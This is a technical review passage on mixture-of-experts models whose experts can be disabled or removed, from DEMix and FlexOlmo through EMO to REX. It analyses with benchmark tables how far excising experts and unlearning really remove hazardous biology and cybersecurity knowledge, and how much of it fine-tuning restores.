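The simplest approach chooses the expert by a label for the text's source instead of using a router. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, collected text from eight sources, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, and gave each source its own expert in every layer. During training, every token of a court opinion went to the legal expert. Each expert trained on the same amount of text, so the model needed no load balancing. All the sources still shared the attention layers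 and the embeddings.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether disabling an expert has the same effect as never training on its source. They compared a full model with 512 million parameters, the same model with one expert disabled, and a model trained from scratch with old books in place of that expert's source. The table gives each model's perplexity on text from that source.

| Source | All experts | Expert disabled | Trained without the source |
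|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight sources | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Disabling an expert raised perplexity by 10.3 on average, 83% as much as never training on the source. For medical papers, the figure was only 65%. The attention layers and embeddings had also learned from the medical text, so Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert can't guarantee the model has forgotten a source. They did not retrain the damaged models to see how much performance would recover. On web pages and news, disabling the expert did more harm than never training on the source, so some of the rise probably comes from disrupting the model rather than from missing knowledge.

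Fixed labels also made the model worse on some sources. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had an average perplexity of 13.8 when given the source of each text, and an ordinary dense model with the same training time did equally well. The labelled experts were better on product reviews (12.6 compared with 14.0) but worse on web pages, news and Reddit (30.6 compared with 28.4), which overlap with other sources. For example, a Reddit comment about a court case could benefit from what the legal expert has learned, but its label sends it only to the Reddit expert. On eight new sources, the best single expert averaged 21.1, compared with 17.8 for the dense model.

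Gururangan and colleagues recovered these losses by mixing experts after training. They weighted each expert, j, by the probability that the text came from its source, using Bayes' rule:

p(j | text so far) ∝ p(text so far | j) p(j)

If medicine and news start out equally likely, and the text so far is three times as probable with the medical expert as with the news expert, the medical expert gets a weight of 0.75 and the news expert 0.25. Mixing experts this way lowered perplexity to 13.4 on the original sources and 17.0 on the new ones, but it requires running several experts on each token. The gain also shows that experts for other sources had learned things useful for the text in question.

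### Experts that data owners can withdraw

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) dealt with the problem of shared attention by freezing it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter dense model on public web text and then froze all its weights. For each of seven further datasets, such as news, code and mathematics, they copied the model's feed-forward networks to make a new expert. They trained only the copy and its router row, with the frozen public expert running alongside so that the two would work together. They then combined all the experts into one model.

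The news dataset affects only the news expert and its router row, apart from an optional round of router tuning on public text. Deleting the expert and its router row therefore deletes everything the model learned from that dataset. When Shi and colleagues did this, the model got worse at writing news stories, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

This guarantee covers a dataset rather than a whole subject. On two sets of mathematics problems, the public model averaged 8.2% and the expert trained on mathematics averaged 53.1%. The expert trained on educational text averaged 13.6%, so some mathematical ability would remain after a developer deleted the mathematics expert. To remove a whole subject this way, someone would have to find every relevant document and put it in the right dataset.

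The separation did not lower the average score when computation was equal. In a test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8% on 24 tasks. A mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3% with the same computation and 51.5% with the same amount of data, which took twice the computation. However, the final FlexOlmo model has only eight experts and uses four of them per token, or 20 of its 37 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about models with hundreds of small experts.

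### A pool of experts for each document

*EMO* avoids labels by assuming that the tokens in one document usually share a subject. For each document, the model averages the router's probabilities over all tokens and pools the d experts with the highest averages. Each token can select experts only from that pool.

Suppose a layer has four experts, d = 2 and each token uses one expert. If a document's average probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its pool consists of experts 1 and 2. A token with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 would normally go to expert 3. Under the restriction, it goes to expert 1, with a rescaled weight of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.67. The token therefore trains expert 1 instead of expert 3, and knowledge of the document's subject becomes concentrated in fewer experts.

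This works only with balancing across the whole batch, because balancing over a few sequences would push each document towards all the experts.

*EMO* draws the pool size d at random for each document, from eight (the number of experts each token uses) up to the full set. An earlier version with a fixed pool of 32 worked best with 32 experts, scoring 36.6% on MMLU, compared with 33.6% with all experts and 29.6% with eight. With random pool sizes, the scores were 37.0%, 38.1% and 33.7%, in the same order.

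The final EMO model uses 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters per token and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The developers compared it with an ordinary model with the same architecture and training data. For each subject area in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, they kept only the experts with the highest average routing probability on sample questions. EMO lost about 1 percentage point with 25% of its experts and about 3 points with 12.5%. The ordinary model lost about 10 points and 15 points, respectively.

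These losses are larger than they look because the full models score so low. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, EMO fell from 42.8% to 39.9% with 16 experts per layer, losing about a sixth of its margin over guessing. A 15-point loss would take the ordinary model from 42.4% almost down to the guessing level. The contrast between the two models is still very clear, and it held when the developers chose the experts with EASY-EP instead.

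Restricting the pool made the full model slightly worse on every group of tests that *EMO* reports except MMLU. The model lost 0.8 points on both MMLU-Pro and a set of nine multiple-choice tests, 1.8 on five tests with written answers, and 1.9 on GSM8K.

To find out what the experts respond to, the developers grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by similarity of routing. In the ordinary model, typical clusters consisted of prepositions, proper names or definite articles, and a single document's tokens were spread across many clusters. In EMO, typical clusters covered health, news reporting or US politics, and most of a document's tokens fell into the same one. The pool restriction partly guarantees that a document's tokens stay together, but EMO learned to group separate documents by subject without labels showing which ones shared a subject.

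The developers also compared expert use across 24 labelled topics from the web. The cosine similarity was above 0.6 for most pairs of topics in the ordinary model, but below 0.4 in EMO. Topics were easier to tell apart in later layers than in early ones.

### Keeping a subject's experts is not removing them

*EMO* suggests that developers could leave experts linked to gambling or adult content out of children's products, or limit access to biomedical experts. But its experiments only keep a subject's experts and remove the others. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test on EMO that removes a subject's experts and keeps the rest.

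The results with small sets of experts show that those experts are sufficient for a subject, but they don't show that the other experts have no knowledge of it. Because pool sizes are random, an average pool contains just over half of the routed experts. A biology document can therefore train dozens of experts besides the 16 or 32 that matter most for biology. The shared expert and the attention layers also process every biology document.

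One result does suggest that knowledge is partly separated. MMLU's miscellaneous category covers many subjects, and the 32 EMO experts selected for it did worse than a 32-expert model trained from scratch. A small set of EMO's experts therefore seems to lack some of the knowledge that other subjects need. The averages above exclude this category because it does not represent a single domain.

They also tried adding the pool restriction late, applying it for 50 billion tokens after ordinary training on 1 trillion. With 32 experts, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO. Some separation can therefore develop late in training, which matters to developers who already have a finished model.

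### Moving knowledge into added experts

Jin and colleagues' method, REX, adds experts to a model that has already finished pretraining. It steers hazardous knowledge into these experts and removes them before release. The developer keeps the full model for authorized users, such as biosecurity researchers.

REX first measures how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general web text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two rates, along with their router rows. Suppose the router selects expert A for 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones, and expert B for 12% and 3%. The difference is 2 points for A and 9 for B, so REX would copy B first. It then scales down the eight originals, by a factor of 0.5 in Qwen3.5, so that they compete less with the copies.

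REX then trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text updates only the original ones, and both update the router. The rest of the model stays frozen. REX also blocks the new experts on general text, so that the model learns to work without them. This masking comes from gradient routing, which *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses to build removable modules into dense models.

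Two extra losses train the router to separate the two kinds of text. The first depends on z, the average share of routing weight that goes to the new experts. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, it is

6 × max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text

max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

If the new experts receive 60% of the weight on hazardous text, the penalty is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, and it disappears once they receive 75%.

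The second loss applies only to general text. Let h be the highest score of any new expert, and s the score of the lowest-ranked original expert that the router would select if the new experts were absent. Before weighting, the loss is

max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

If s is 1.20 and h is 1.15, the penalty is the gap between them, 0.05. The loss is needed because REX blocks the new experts only during this training. Afterwards, their scores must be low enough to keep them from running on general text.

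After this training, the new experts received 65–76% of the routing weight on biosecurity text, up from 17–27% just after copying. On cybersecurity text, they received 35–47%.

REX then removes the new experts and their router rows. A cleanup step applies RMU to the remaining experts in three early layers. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes hidden states on hazardous text towards a random direction. To fine-tune the model later, the developer puts the removed experts back, trains the whole model and removes them again before release.

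"Relocation" only partly describes what REX did. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 on biology, Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero, so those experts remained copies of the old ones with a little random noise. In these cases, REX moved knowledge by copying it, weakening the original experts and retraining them on general text.

### What excision removes

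The main measure of success is WMDP, a set of four-option questions designed to estimate hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Specialists based the questions on scenarios in which a model might help an attacker, and experts from at least two organizations checked each question.

Jin and colleagues' most striking result is for Qwen3.5, where removing the added experts lowered the score on the biology questions, WMDP-Bio, from 80.8% to 32.4%, while MMLU fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%. They conclude that the removed experts store the hazardous knowledge. But the full and excised models had both already been through the cleanup. The table compares the two at each stage.

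| Model | Stage | WMDP-Bio, full model | WMDP-Bio, experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Before cleanup | 81.8 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | After cleanup | 80.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | After fine-tuning | 81.7 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | Before cleanup | 79.4 | 64.3 |
| Intern-S2 | After cleanup | 61.9 | 29.6 |
| Intern-S2 | After fine-tuning | 78.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | Before cleanup | 76.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 4 | After cleanup | 71.0 | 33.6 |
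| Gemma 4 | After fine-tuning | 76.4 | 41.3 |

Before cleanup, Qwen3.5 still answered 62.9% of the questions correctly without the added experts, keeping about 65% of the original model's margin over guessing. Intern-S2 kept 67% and Gemma 4 kept 84%. Most of the knowledge that WMDP-Bio measures was still available outside the experts that were supposed to hold it.

The gap grew after cleanup probably because the added experts let biology text bypass the damage. The cleanup scrambles the original experts' output in three layers. When the added experts are restored, they receive most of the routing weight on biology text, so the scrambled output has less influence and later layers can use the knowledge they still hold. Jin and colleagues could test this by restoring the added experts in only those three layers. If the score recovered, the added experts would mainly be bypassing the damage rather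 than storing the biology knowledge themselves.

In REX's test of removing random experts from Intern-S2 before cleanup, the choice of experts mattered. WMDP-Bio scores ranged from 77.9% to 80.1% across five random selections, compared with 64.3% when the added experts were removed. MMLU was about 82% either way. But the added experts handle much of the biology text by design, while random experts handle little of it, so the lower score could reflect either the knowledge stored in the added experts or how heavily the model uses them. A more informative control would be to delete the eight experts per layer that REX copies from the original model, without any further training.

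The extra training steps also failed to concentrate more of the knowledge in the removable experts. Intern-S2 scored 68.4% after excision with gradient masking alone and 64.3% with the complete method. But removing the experts lowered the score by 15.8 points with masking alone and by 15.1 points with the complete method. The extra steps had already lowered the full model's score, so they weakened the knowledge throughout the model.

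Removing the added experts before cleanup lowered cybersecurity scores by 14.4 points for Qwen3.5 and 12.8 for Intern-S2, but by only 1.5 for Gemma 4. After cleanup, removing them from Gemma 4 lowered its scores by 9.5 points on both WMDP-Cyber and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most of the loss in mathematics disappeared after fine-tuning.

### Excision, cleanup and later fine-tuning

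To separate the effects of the two steps, Jin and colleagues also applied the cleanup to the original models without adding or removing experts. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning as the unlearned models, on text without life-science material. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores before and after this fine-tuning.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5: before | Qwen3.5: after | Intern-S2: before | Intern-S2: after | Gemma 4: before | Gemma 4: after |
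|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Cleanup only | 41.6 | 78.8 | 33.3 | 81.0 | 48.5 | 71.5 |
| Excision and cleanup | 32.4 | 63.0 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 33.6 | 55.7 |
| Excision and cleanup, with the experts back during fine-tuning | 32.4 | 42.8 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

Cleanup accounts for most of the drop in scores before fine-tuning. In Intern-S2, cleanup alone lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 50 points, and excising the added experts lowered it by less than 4 more. After fine-tuning, the effect of cleanup alone had almost disappeared in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2. But in all three cases, fine-tuned models that had also lost the added experts scored about 16 points lower than those with cleanup alone.

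Putting the added experts back during fine-tuning lowered the final scores by another 10 to 20 points. Jin and colleagues explain that the router sends text related to biology to the added experts, so whatever the model relearns is stored there and removed with them. Another possible reason is that fine-tuning repairs the scrambled layers less when the added experts let the model bypass them. In that case, the released model would still contain the knowledge, and someone could recover it by repairing those layers.

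This matters for the claim that REX resists fine-tuning better than other methods. After fine-tuning, REX scored 42.8% on Qwen3.5, well below the 78.3% for RMU, which had the lowest score before fine-tuning among the competing methods that left the model usable. NPO, another unlearning method, ended slightly lower than RMU, at 76.0%, but it had hardly reduced the score before fine-tuning. However, REX had the added experts in place during fine-tuning, and a member of the public who downloads the model would not have them. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the excised Qwen3.5 model directly, which is the fairer comparison for such a user. That model ended at 63.0%, still 15 points below RMU but much closer to the original model's score than 42.8% is. They did not fine-tune the final released model any further.

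They also did not fine-tune it on biology text, as someone trying to restore the knowledge would. Roland and colleagues did this kind of test on their dense models, fine-tuning them on about half a million tokens from each removed domain, and found that they resisted relearning the domain about as well as models never trained on it.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

MMLU scores drop by a few points overall but by much more in biology and medicine. Jin and colleagues separated ten biology and health subjects from the rest of the test.

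| Model | Biology and health: original | Biology and health: excised and cleaned | Biology and health: after fine-tuning | Other subjects: original | Other subjects: excised and cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 79.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 73.1 | 70.3 |

These subjects make up 15% of the questions but account for 57–75% of the fall in the overall score. Cleanup alone left Intern-S2 at 85.8% on them, so nearly all the damage there came from moving and removing experts. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that excision removes knowledge that cleanup only hides. It also means the public model is much less useful to a medical student. The cybersecurity versions lost 15 to 23 points on computer science questions.

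The way REX chooses its experts probably contributes to the damage. It compares hazardous text with general web text, which favours experts that handle biology of any kind. Comparing hazardous biology with harmless biology might pick out a narrower set, if one exists.

### What a multiple-choice score can miss

Li, Pan and colleagues left the most sensitive information out of WMDP because publishing it would help attackers. Its questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous information, lies close to it or forms part of it. A high score therefore does not show that a model could help someone build a weapon, which also requires combining many steps correctly.

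They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the necessary knowledge. This is reasonable for an ordinary model but not for one that has been through unlearning, because fine-tuning on unrelated text can restore most of its score.

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge only with WMDP-Bio's multiple-choice questions. Zhou and colleagues' results on Chinese questions suggest that damage to a model can affect multiple-choice answers much more than other uses of the same knowledge. A model with experts removed might therefore fail WMDP-Bio but still be able to explain a laboratory procedure in writing. To test this, specialists would need to grade the model's written answers from before and after fine-tuning on biology.
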